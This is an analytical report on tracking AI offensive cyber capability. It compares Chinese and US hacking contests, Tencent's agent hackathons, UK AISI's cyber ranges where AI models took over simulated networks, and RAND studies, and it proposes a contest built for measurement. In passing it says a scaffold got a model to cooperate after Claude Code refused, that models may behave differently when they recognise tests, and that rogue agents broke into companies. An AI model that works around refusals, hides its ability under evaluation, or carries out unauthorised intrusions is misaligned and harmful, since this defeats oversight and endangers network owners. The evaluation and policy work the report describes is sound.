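Until 2018, outsiders could compare the best Chinese hackers with everyone else at Pwn2Own, an international contest that began in 2007. Contestants use zero-days to break into current products, such as web browsers and phones. The organisers pay for each success and report the flaw to the product's maker. The contest introduced an overall title in 2016, and Chinese companies won it at every event until they stopped coming, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, in a Bloomberg story carried by Insurance Journal.

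In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, publicly criticised this success and argued that flaws found by Chinese experts should stay in China. No Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own the following year. The 2018 notice on contests also reminded hackers that they had to apply to the Ministry of Public Security before travelling to compete abroad.

Pwn2Own tests human hackers, but the absence of Chinese teams also matters for tracking AI, because human experts are often the first to make full use of a new tool. If those teams still attended, a sudden jump in the number of flaws they brought would be an early hint that their tools had improved.

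China set up its own version, the Tianfu Cup, in 2018, and the results were public for several years. *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that participants earned $1.9 million in 2021 for exploits against Windows, Apple's iOS, the Chrome browser and other products. The contest then shifted towards Chinese products, paused in 2024 and 2025, and returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, organised by the Ministry of Public Security.

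Outsiders know very little about the 2026 Tianfu Cup. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports that the prize pool fell to one million yuan, about $140,000, and that the official website blocked foreign visitors before going offline. The targets included the iPhone 17 and Windows 11, but the organisers published no results, so outsiders don't know whether the hackers broke into any of them. The state could have other ways of rewarding hackers, so the smaller prize pool isn't evidence that they were weaker.

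There is some evidence that the Chinese state has used flaws from these contests. In 2019 Google reported that a flaw shown at the first Tianfu Cup closely resembled one used in a hacking campaign against Uyghurs, a persecuted minority in China. Leaked chat logs from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, contain a reference to asking the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. US prosecutors have since charged several i-Soon employees with attacks on behalf of Chinese intelligence agencies, and China rejects the allegations.

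### Who must report a flaw, and to whom

According to Cary and Benincasa, the 2018 notice required contests to disclose the flaws they found to "public security and other relevant departments". A second set of rules, from 2021, covers flaws found in any kind of work, but sources describe these rules differently. According to the Bloomberg story, flaws must be reported directly to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. Cary and Benincasa say that, read strictly, the rules require a contestant to tell the product's maker and nobody else until a patch is public. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules explicitly support giving information directly to makers, including foreign ones.

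The accounts are consistent if the 48-hour deadline applies to product makers and not to the people who find the flaws. The state would still learn of a flaw early, but through the company. Cary and Benincasa add that, in practice, some Chinese researchers report flaws to the government system themselves out of fear.

The rules can hide one of the best kinds of evidence about automatic systems, the real zero-days they find. Those found by machines in AIxCC became public because the organisers reported them to the projects. If a Chinese system found just as many, outsiders would see at most a series of patches, with no sign of who or what had found the flaws. The rules matter much less for contests that use only synthetic vulnerabilities, because planted flaws are useless for spying.

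### Automated contests from 2022 to 2026

There is little public evidence of automated contests in China in 2022 and 2023, perhaps only because they took place inside larger events, as the Robot Hacking Game in the Wangding Cup does. The Matrix Cup of 2024 had an AI challenge, but the organisers did not disclose the contest's results. One organiser mentioned in a post that about 100 vulnerabilities were found across the whole event, but did not say whether AI helped find any of them.

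The record is much better from November 2025, when the technology company Tencent held a contest for agents built on language models. The agents had seven days to break into prepared systems automatically. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon* (2025) reports that 238 teams and 518 people took part. Tencent held a second edition in April 2026. Tencent Cloud's *Tsec-Hackathon*, the contest's official collection of materials, gives a total of more than 800 teams for the two editions, so at least 560 must have entered the second.

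Tencent's prizes were modest as well, with 60,000 yuan (about $8,400) for the winner and 220,000 yuan in all. But building an entry had become far cheaper than in 2017. A team called Bytex reports spending 7,692 yuan (about $1,080) on its run in the second edition. It used several equal agents with no fixed roles, which picked up tasks from a shared board. Bytex was the only team to solve every task, yet it came third. SourcePulse's *Tsec-Hackathon*, a summary of the same materials, explains that the final score also counted a presentation. The official ranking therefore doesn't measure ability alone.

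The two editions are the closest thing to public trend data from China, but as with other contests, their results are hard to compare. Tencent describes a progression from early feasibility tests to complex scenarios, which suggests that it deliberately made the second set of tasks harder. If so, comparing raw scores would understate the progress. One team rose from seventh place to first in five months, but its rank also depended on how its rivals performed.

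Tencent has published enough to allow a better comparison. It links to code from 12 of the top 20 teams in the first edition and seven of the top 20 in the second, though not from the first edition's winner. It also links to the teams' full conversation logs and a report on which models they used. Someone with access to the April tasks could run the November agents on them, first with November's models and then with April's. The first run would show how hard the new tasks were, and the second would show how much the newer models had contributed. Tencent warns that each edition's results reflect only what agents could do in that month.

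In August 2026 the Hong Kong government and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a mainland body, helped organise another contest for autonomous agents. HKPC's *40 Teams Gather in Hong Kong to Compete* (2026), a press release from the Hong Kong Productivity Council, reports that 20 of the 40 finalists came from the mainland, 18 from Hong Kong and two from overseas. Prizes totalled HK$180,000, about $23,000. The agents faced known types of flaw and simulated zero-days. The release gives no scores, and the organisers held back the awards until late September.

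### Secrecy on both sides

In these cases, how much outsiders can learn depends more on who organises a contest than on the country. Tencent, a private company that wants to attract talent and attention, published code and logs. The police ministry and the PLA have published far less. Integrity Tech, which stages contests for both companies and the state, falls in between. Its annual report says that it supported more than 120 contests and drills in 2024, and that it withholds or disguises some information because it involves state or commercial secrets. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had taken over a network of hijacked devices that Integrity Tech ran in connection with Flax Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. A company with such ties has good reasons to keep its contest records private.

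The same annual report describes an automatic hacking platform that the company has finished developing, at a cost of about 16 million yuan ($2.3 million). The platform automatically tests a network for weaknesses, from mapping its machines to trying weak passwords and scanning for vulnerabilities. This sounds closer to a very thorough scanner than to a system that discovers new flaws in code. Outsiders can still learn more about automatic hacking at Integrity Tech from this report than from the published results of all the Games the company has hosted.

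American contests have been far more open than the PLA's. DARPA released the code that the machines produced in 2016 and required the AIxCC finalists to publish their systems. Anyone in China can study this material, but outsiders cannot study the winner of the 2017 Games. The story of the copied entry suggests that this openness helps competitors, though only to a limited extent, since the copy lost. According to the headline of a 2017 article that Cary cites from the news site CyberScoop, Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners of DARPA's contest. If so, the published material did not contain everything a serious competitor wanted.

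The AIxCC systems are probably more useful to copy than the 2016 systems because they work on ordinary software. They also help people who maintain software, which is largely why DARPA required their publication. Tencent's contest has made the exchange less one-sided, since an American company can now download a leading Chinese agent in the same way.

The United States also keeps a great deal secret. Cary allows that it may have classified programmes alongside DARPA's public ones. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on China's cyber policy, told Bloomberg that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA keep flaws secret so that they can attack other countries' systems, and that "China's the same." In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released a collection of exploits allegedly stolen from the NSA. Observers could not have learned from that year's public contest that such a collection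 existed.

American AI companies also withhold some models from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The AIxCC finalists relied mostly on commercially available models, so a Chinese analyst who read all their code would have learned nothing about the unreleased ones.

### Testing Chinese models directly

Outsiders can get around some of this secrecy because many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download such a model without an invitation from the Chinese government and give it the same tasks, tools and time as an American one. Controlling the tasks and effort in this way avoids most of the problems of comparing contests.

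The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, did this in 2025 with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in American models looking better, but other researchers can download the same weights and check the results. A more serious limitation is that the results came out in September 2025, before either of Tencent's contests, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

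A test of this kind measures a model with the tester's own scaffold, which may be worse than what a skilled Chinese team would build. Using the code Tencent published, a testing body could run one of the best agents from the April 2026 contest with a Chinese open-weight model, which would come close to recreating a real Chinese entrant. This would give a better lower bound on capability than testing the model with a basic scaffold or relying on the contest ranking alone.

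Such tests can't measure models that Chinese companies keep private, or systems that the PLA has built around public ones. An army laboratory could take the same open weights, train them further on flaws that contestants had reported to the state, and get a much stronger system without anything changing in public. The outside test would still score the published model correctly, but the score would increasingly understate what the laboratory could do.

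## How contests compare with standing tests by institutes and laboratories

The American test of DeepSeek's models needed no entrants, prizes or fixed date. Institutes and AI developers keep sets of tasks that they can run on any model as soon as they have access to it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, on 16 July 2026. A week later, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American report on the model's hacking ability. No yearly contest can match that speed, but standing tests also have weaknesses, and in 2025 some of their results were more reassuring than those of the contests.

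### The first simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. It started with tasks adapted from public CTFs. Ghanem (2025), *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, describes such tasks as too simple, unrealistic, and lacking the monitoring that real defenders do. AISI therefore began to build its own cyber ranges, in which an attacker must take many steps in sequence.

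One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from mapping a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. The attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. Counting steps is useful because it shows this kind of partial progress, which a CTF puzzle hides.

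According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), AISI reported on 30 April that a second developer's model had also finished, in two of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three of ten for that model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Two equally able models would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better. Its three successes on Cooling Tower, a range about industrial systems that the first version had failed to complete, are stronger evidence.

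*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by July an open model, Kimi K3, could also finish the test, succeeding once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a full-length run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

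### The fall of Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. The network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines watches for attacks. AISI had deliberately left a route for the attacker in The Last Ones but left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own.

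On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had obtained the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password in every completed run. This would give them control of the research group's Windows systems. The models began on a machine connected to the network, without a login.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
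|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

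Repeated runs give standing tests an advantage over most contests, where each entrant plays once and a crash can ruin the result. A model with a true success rate below 78% would win all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. The 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, though AISI first spent five months building the range.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the result shows what the model can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from it. Nobody, human or AI, responded to alerts, whereas a real security team might notice an intruder who works for 15 hours. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they ran badly inside the simulation. That may matter because the target was a login secret.

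The most serious problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as internal and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test therefore shows little about whether models can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version.

The comparison between the models is better supported than the claim about real networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, apparently had the same head start and failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve against none is a large difference, although AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or better prompts. AISI also reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

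### RAND repeats its own measurement

The American research organisation RAND used the same CTF challenges in two studies. In the first, novices and more technical people had eight hours to try the challenges with frontier chatbots of August 2025. AI assistance made no statistically significant difference, and the participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

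The challenges were the same, so easier tasks can't explain the improvement, but the models were newer and an agent had replaced a person typing into a chatbot. The switch to an agent could account for much of the improvement, because vague prompts often held back the players that Tang and colleagues recorded. RAND could separate the two effects by running Claude Code, which already existed in August 2025, with a model from that month.

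The claim about novices is also an inference. RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. A novice could probably do the same, but the second study did not have one try. In one run, a model used what a different model had already done to the target, so the run took less time and money. That makes the run a poor measure of the model's own ability, although real attackers could benefit in the same way.

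### How much a year hides

If ability doubles every d months and editions of a contest are T months apart, then between two editions it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d).

With d = 4 and T = 12, ability grows eightfold between one edition and the next. Ability here means the time horizon at the tester's chosen success rate.

Published estimates differ on how quickly the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles. Peters (2025) estimated a doubling time of about five months in *Extending cyber task horizons*. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. AISI's estimate fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026.

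| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth between yearly editions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters, June 2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months is the most recent of these estimates and probably the best to use, although it may already be out of date. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, the best model a year later would complete tasks of about 94 minutes at the same success rate.

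Suppose a government wants to know when AI passes some dangerous level of ability. If AI does so at a random time between yearly contests, the next contest is six months away on average, and by then ability has grown to about 2.4 times that level. In the worst case, it has grown to 5.9 times that level. Holding the contest every three months would reduce the worst case to about 1.6 times.

The 4.7-month figure is uncertain. It ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model is left out, which means yearly growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Newer models gain more from a higher limit, so the cap probably makes growth look slower than it is. Mythos Preview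 and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, and AISI did not know in May whether faster growth had begun.

Contests can also miss almost the whole rise on a particular kind of task. With the time-horizon curve used earlier for linking (b = 0.7), a system that solves 20% of a set of equally hard tasks would solve 60% a year later and 90% after two years. Yearly contests would measure that rise at two or three points. But Zero Energy went from no successes to nothing but successes within five months of Sol's release. If contests had included it in July 2026 and July 2027, the results would have gone from total failure to total success without showing when the change happened.

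### Which warning came first

| Date | Contest or test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Contest: AI vs Humans | Agents solved 19 of 20 easy to medium tasks |
| April 2025 | Contests: PlaidCTF and DEF CON qualifier | Claude solved nothing |
| June 2025 | Test: Peters | Best models had a 6-minute horizon at 50% success |
| August 2025 | Contest: AIxCC final | Systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and at least 18 real ones |
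| April 2026 | Test: The Last Ones | First completion, by Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | Test: RAND | Agents solved every challenge in under an hour |
| July 2026 | Test: The Last Ones | An open model finished once in ten attempts |
| December 2026 | Test: Zero Energy | Both Astra models finished every completed run |

For ordinary puzzles, the contests gave earlier warning. Agents solved nearly every puzzle at AI vs Humans months before RAND's participants struggled with chatbots. The tasks were different, but contest entrants had an incentive to find the best way to use a model, which by March 2025 was already to run it as an agent. A policymaker who read only RAND's first study would have thought the risk was lower than it was.

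Time horizon estimates from 2025 show a similar gap. Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of about an hour from the March contests, ten times Peters's June estimate. At a doubling time of five months, a tenfold difference amounts to nearly 17 months of progress. Much of the gap may arise because Petrov and Volkov compared agents with the median contest participant. Peters also gave each model a single attempt at each task, while contest entrants could try again.

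Eight months before AISI reported that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, AIxCC showed that automatic systems could find flaws in large real programs. But AIxCC did not require working exploits, so it could not have shown that the systems could also exploit those flaws.

The standing tests gave a clearer warning about attacks on whole networks. None of the 2025 contests in the table required an agent to complete an attack with dozens of steps, and their scores gave little reason to expect a completed takeover in April 2026. The scores of zero at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier might even have suggested that serious attacks were years away.

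Before anyone outside OpenAI could use Astra, the company announced that preliminary results from its own tests were too strong to rule out a "Critical" rating. Under its rules, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated one level lower.

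Institutes may test a model early but publish the results later. AISI had its estimate of 4.7 months in February 2026 but published it in May. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, but its public report came two weeks after OpenAI's own safety document of 17 November. The organiser of a contest with a public scoreboard has little room to delay results.

### Access, control and outside effort

An institute can test models that contest entrants can't obtain, and can test them without safeguards. It can also give two models identical tasks, budgets and tools. The security company Irregular did this for OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the challenges were all equally hard, the gap would be about 1.2 units on the Rasch scale, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 1.7. This estimate is far more precise than the one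 from the earlier comparison of two 20-task contests.

Controlled tests often use a plain scaffold, and how much this hurts performance depends on the task. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. They built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, which directs several agents at once and saves summaries so it can keep working for many hours.

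| Scaffold, running GPT-5 | CTF tasks solved | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent (simple) | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |

On CTF tasks from the Cybench collection, the difference between the model's scores with ARTEMIS and with a simpler scaffold was small enough to be chance. On the live network, the same model scored almost three times as much with ARTEMIS. The simple agent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS used all ten hours that counted. A version of ARTEMIS that used several different models scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals. Each set-up had one scored run on the network, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a tester with a basic scaffold could clearly miss a good deal on long tasks. AISI accordingly calls its Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling".

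Contests draw on many people's ideas for scaffolds and use tasks that the tester did not write. When one institute writes a range, a single mistake can affect every run, as the router mistake did in the Zero Energy range. Ten contests run by ten organisers will contain more mistakes in total, but those mistakes are unlikely to all make AI look stronger in the same way. Contests also let outsiders choose which AI systems to enter. AISI has so far reported only OpenAI models on Zero Energy, so its results there don't show whether Anthropic's or Google's models would do as well.

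Contest entrants have to work with models as released to the public. In the university study, Claude Code refused the task outright, but ARTEMIS got the same underlying model to cooperate. A low contest score may therefore reflect a refusal that a determined attacker would get around.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release as a result. It can happen in contests too, because a task that involves finding a flag is obviously artificial. But the prize gives entrants a reason to look for ways to get full performance from a model they suspect is holding back.

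### Standing tests run out too

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The test was saturated on first use. AISI's older set of short tasks was already saturated by May, when Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, described this as a general problem in July.

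Contests can still saturate after they are turned into standing tests. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2025) packaged several kinds of contest so that anyone could rerun them. One of the puzzle sets was already saturated by publication in October 2025. Agents succeeded in 20–40% of the attack and defence scenarios, which left more room for improvement, but the choice of scaffold for a model could change the result by a factor of up to 2.6.

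Testers can replace tasks that are no longer useful, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the technology company noze, reports that the model scored 100% on the original version and 39% on one rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. As with old and new CTF tasks, the model may have remembered the older flaws, the newer tasks may be harder, or both.

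A standing test that needs new tasks every few months has the same linking problem as a yearly contest. AISI calls Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference. It can address this more easily than most contest organisers because it can run older models on each new range, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol never succeeded, so AISI cannot use its results to measure the difference. It would need a model that sometimes succeeds, or intermediate goals that give partial credit.

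## The case for and against a standing public contest

Several researchers have called for more public hacking contests, but most want them for reasons other than tracking AI. A contest built for tracking would be quite different from DARPA's and could be much cheaper. It might still speed up development of the ability it measures.

### Who has proposed what

Cary wanted the United States to hold public contests with prizes "large enough to turn winners into businesses", to keep any lead over China in automatic hacking tools. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, recommended more government contests on the security of AI systems and on AI for cybersecurity. They think contests are good value because the sponsor usually pays only for success, while the entrants carry most of the risk of failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest ways to make a successor to AIxCC more useful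 to researchers and open-source maintainers, including better logs, baseline systems built by the organisers, and a track with little computing power, since few maintainers can spend hundreds of dollars on each search.

Petrov and Volkov propose using hacking contests to track AI capabilities. They suggest that agencies fund prizes and coordination for AI tracks at existing capture-the-flag contests, since organisers already hold hundreds of these a year. They expect that the tracks might need little or no further funding once they become popular. AI developers could then compare the results with their own internal tests.

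This plan is cheap because other people write the tasks, but they have no reason to keep the difficulty constant from year to year. The results would therefore give useful lower bounds on AI capabilities but no reliable trend. Human solve times could partly correct for changes in difficulty, if the people worked without AI. Hack The Box already records the time between a participant first opening a task and submitting the flag.

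The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* includes a kind of contest, an "AI hackathon" in which American academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by a Georgetown University think tank, describes it as crowdsourced vulnerability testing. The results would show how easily people can break AI systems, not how well AI systems can break into other software. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate frontier models' hacking risks with the developers.

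In June 2026 the US government chose a more secretive approach. Executive Order 14409 gave several departments 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking ability (Federal Register). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework on time. Developers do not have to take part, but those that do may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners.

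In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. That would make errors less likely, but hospitals, software companies and foreign governments still would not see the results. A public contest could give them a rougher measurement of their own and let them question an official assessment that seemed inconsistent with it.

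### Speeding up the ability it measures

The benefits that Cary sees in contests are also the main reason to worry about them. Cary credits the Chinese contests with spurring innovation, connecting researchers and letting them repeatedly test and improve their tools. A contest meant only for measurement would do some of this too, because entrants improve their systems to win. It could also prompt rivals to act, as the 2016 contest prompted China. Governments can take the tools that entrants reveal. Cary cites an MIT Technology Review report that the Chinese government watched hacking contests for new tools and quickly used them against surveillance targets in Xinjiang.

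How much a contest adds depends on what would happen without it. In 2016, DARPA's prizes gave people a rare reason to build a complete automatic system. Ten years later, AI developers are making their models better at hacking without any prize. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that the gains are not limited to the most expensive models. Rival governments can also read about the leading models' hacking ability in announcements from OpenAI and AISI, so the results of another contest would probably change their plans very little.

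Publishing scaffolds is a more serious concern, because it lets attackers get more from models they already have. A contest pays people to build scaffolds like ARTEMIS, which nearly tripled GPT-5's score on a live network. DARPA could justify publishing the AIxCC systems because they also repair software, but a contest that rewards working attacks should publish scores quickly and withhold the code.

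DARPA wanted better systems, so it paid the AIxCC finalists to spend a year improving theirs. An organiser who only wants to know what current systems can do should offer far smaller prizes and far less time.

### What the millions paid for

DARPA spent about $9 million on prizes for the Cyber Grand Challenge, according to Crawford and Wulkan, and DARPA put the AIxCC prizes at $29.5 million. Both sums are unusually large for a government contest. Crawford and Wulkan found 814 federal contests from 2010 to 2020, which offered about $300,000 in prizes on average. The 71 that dealt with AI offered $21 million in total, less than AIxCC alone.

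Most of the AIxCC money paid for development. In the final, the seven systems used about $359,000 worth of computing and AI models, equal to 1.2% of the prize money. A tracking contest could avoid most of the development cost, because companies have already paid to build the models it would test.

The table gives a rough budget for one edition. The cost per task and the prize fund are guesses. The cost per run is about $6 if the tasks are like those in Tang and colleagues' university contest, and $168 if they are as long as the Zero Energy range.

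| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | 60 tasks at $5,000 each | $300,000 |
| Running the systems | 6 systems, 5 runs per task | $11,000 to $302,000 |
| Prizes | One fund for outside teams | $100,000 |
| Total | | $411,000 to $702,000 |

Four editions a year would cost between $1.6 million and $2.8 million, plus the salaries of permanent staff. The AIxCC prize money would cover that for at least ten years. But the estimate depends heavily on the cost of each task. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. If the average task cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, task writing alone would cost $12 million a year. An affordable contest would have to consist mostly of short tasks, with perhaps one or two large networks that the organisers reuse.

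### Developers who stay away

Petrov and Volkov invited two frontier AI developers to their first contest, and one accepted. A developer that enters might send a weak system, either to seem harmless or because nobody had time to prepare a better one.

Organisers can run any model that is on sale or available for download without the developer's cooperation. Outside teams can also enter the same model with a better scaffold, so if the developer's own entry did badly, another team could win a prize by showing that the model can do more.

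Unreleased models are harder to include because only the developer can provide them. The organisers could offer to test each model privately, then repeat the same tasks once it is public. If the released model did much better, the developer would have to explain why. The developer might have improved the model in the meantime, but the risk of an awkward comparison would discourage deliberately weak entries. Neither a contest nor the American government's voluntary framework can force a developer to take part, though.

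### Helping attackers

Attackers can use contest scores to learn which model hacks best. Well-funded attackers can also learn this by testing the models themselves, but a hospital's security staff probably don't have time to. Publishing only the scores therefore seems likely to help defenders more than attackers, though it may save less skilled criminals some experimenting.

Real flaws are much more sensitive than planted ones, which exist only in the contest's own copy of the code. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the AIxCC systems found 25 real flaws in the final and produced patches for only 12 of them. If the organisers had published every result at once, attackers would have learned about flaws that had no patch ready. The organisers instead reported the flaws privately to the projects, and any later contest that uses real software should do the same.

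Secrecy also has a drawback. If only governments and a few chosen companies know how capable a model is, everyone else has to prepare for attacks without knowing how urgent the work is.

### When every task falls

A contest will eventually saturate, as standing tests do. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an example. Organisers can delay saturation by keeping a reserve of tasks that no current system solves and adding a few to each edition. They should first check that skilled people can solve the reserve tasks, to exclude any that depend on guesswork. Partial credit for the steps of a long attack would also help.

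Contests can measure growth in AI hacking ability only as long as somebody can write tasks too hard for AI. If the organisers hired the best task writers they could find and the next model still solved everything, they could no longer measure growth. They would still have learned that AI could beat experts at any problem the organisers could set and check within a few days. A government could act on that without an exact growth rate, but it would still not know how well AI could run a hacking campaign lasting months.

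### A contest built to measure

The design below deals with the objections as far as a design can. Each feature protects against a particular failure and has a cost.

| Feature | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secret anchor tasks | Easier tasks look like better systems | Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, and a leak ruins them |
| Several unchanged reference systems | The same, even if the anchors leak | Staff must maintain old software and replace references that become too weak |
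| Track with a fixed scaffold and budget | More effort or spending looks like a better model | Scores understate what skilled users can achieve |
| Open track with prizes | A plain scaffold hides what attackers could do | Spending and human help vary between entrants |
| Full logs | Crashes, copied flags and human help go unnoticed | Entrants reveal their methods to the organisers |
| Confidential route for unreleased models | The contest misses the strongest models | The public must trust the organisers |
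| Delayed release of dangerous detail | Attackers copy exploits and scaffolds | Researchers and defenders wait for the same material |
| Four editions a year | A jump in ability goes unseen for up to a year | Task writers must produce four sets |

In the fixed track, the organisers run each leading model themselves with the same tools and budget, so a rise in scores over the years would mostly reflect better models. In the open track, anyone may use any scaffold and spend their own money, so the best score is a better guide to what attackers could do. The gap between the tracks would show how much capability the fixed track's plain scaffold misses, and if it widened, the organisers should update that scaffold.

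Some of these features conflict. Anchor tasks must stay secret, but testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. If a developer won't agree to delete them, the organisers would have to test its models only on new tasks and rely on the reference systems.

A contest that tests commercial models is also harder to seal off, because it needs an outside connection to reach them. DARPA ran the 2016 final on a network with no internet connection. In AIxCC, each system had its own isolated network but still needed a connection to commercial AI models. Leaving a connection open is a greater concern now than it was in 2025. Stanciuc reports that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies weeks before the White House finished its testing framework. Organisers would need to allow traffic only to the model's developer, monitor that connection, and be ready to stop a run.

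A contest that collected full logs would be a big improvement on AIxCC. Zhang and colleagues usually could not work out why a system had found or missed a particular flaw, because teams uploaded only some of their logs and did not have to keep them in order. They recommend recording intermediate results, decisions and the state of the system's environment. The organisers could collect much of this by routing every request to an AI model through their own server. Entrants might accept this more readily if the organisers promised to keep the logs private for a fixed period.

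The confidential route needs a rule against selective reporting. A developer should have to agree before the test that the organisers will publish the result, for example when the model is released or after six months, whichever is sooner. Until then, the organisers could publish only the best score among all unreleased models, without naming the developer. If only one developer took part, everyone in the industry might guess which one it was, so anonymity would work better with three or four.

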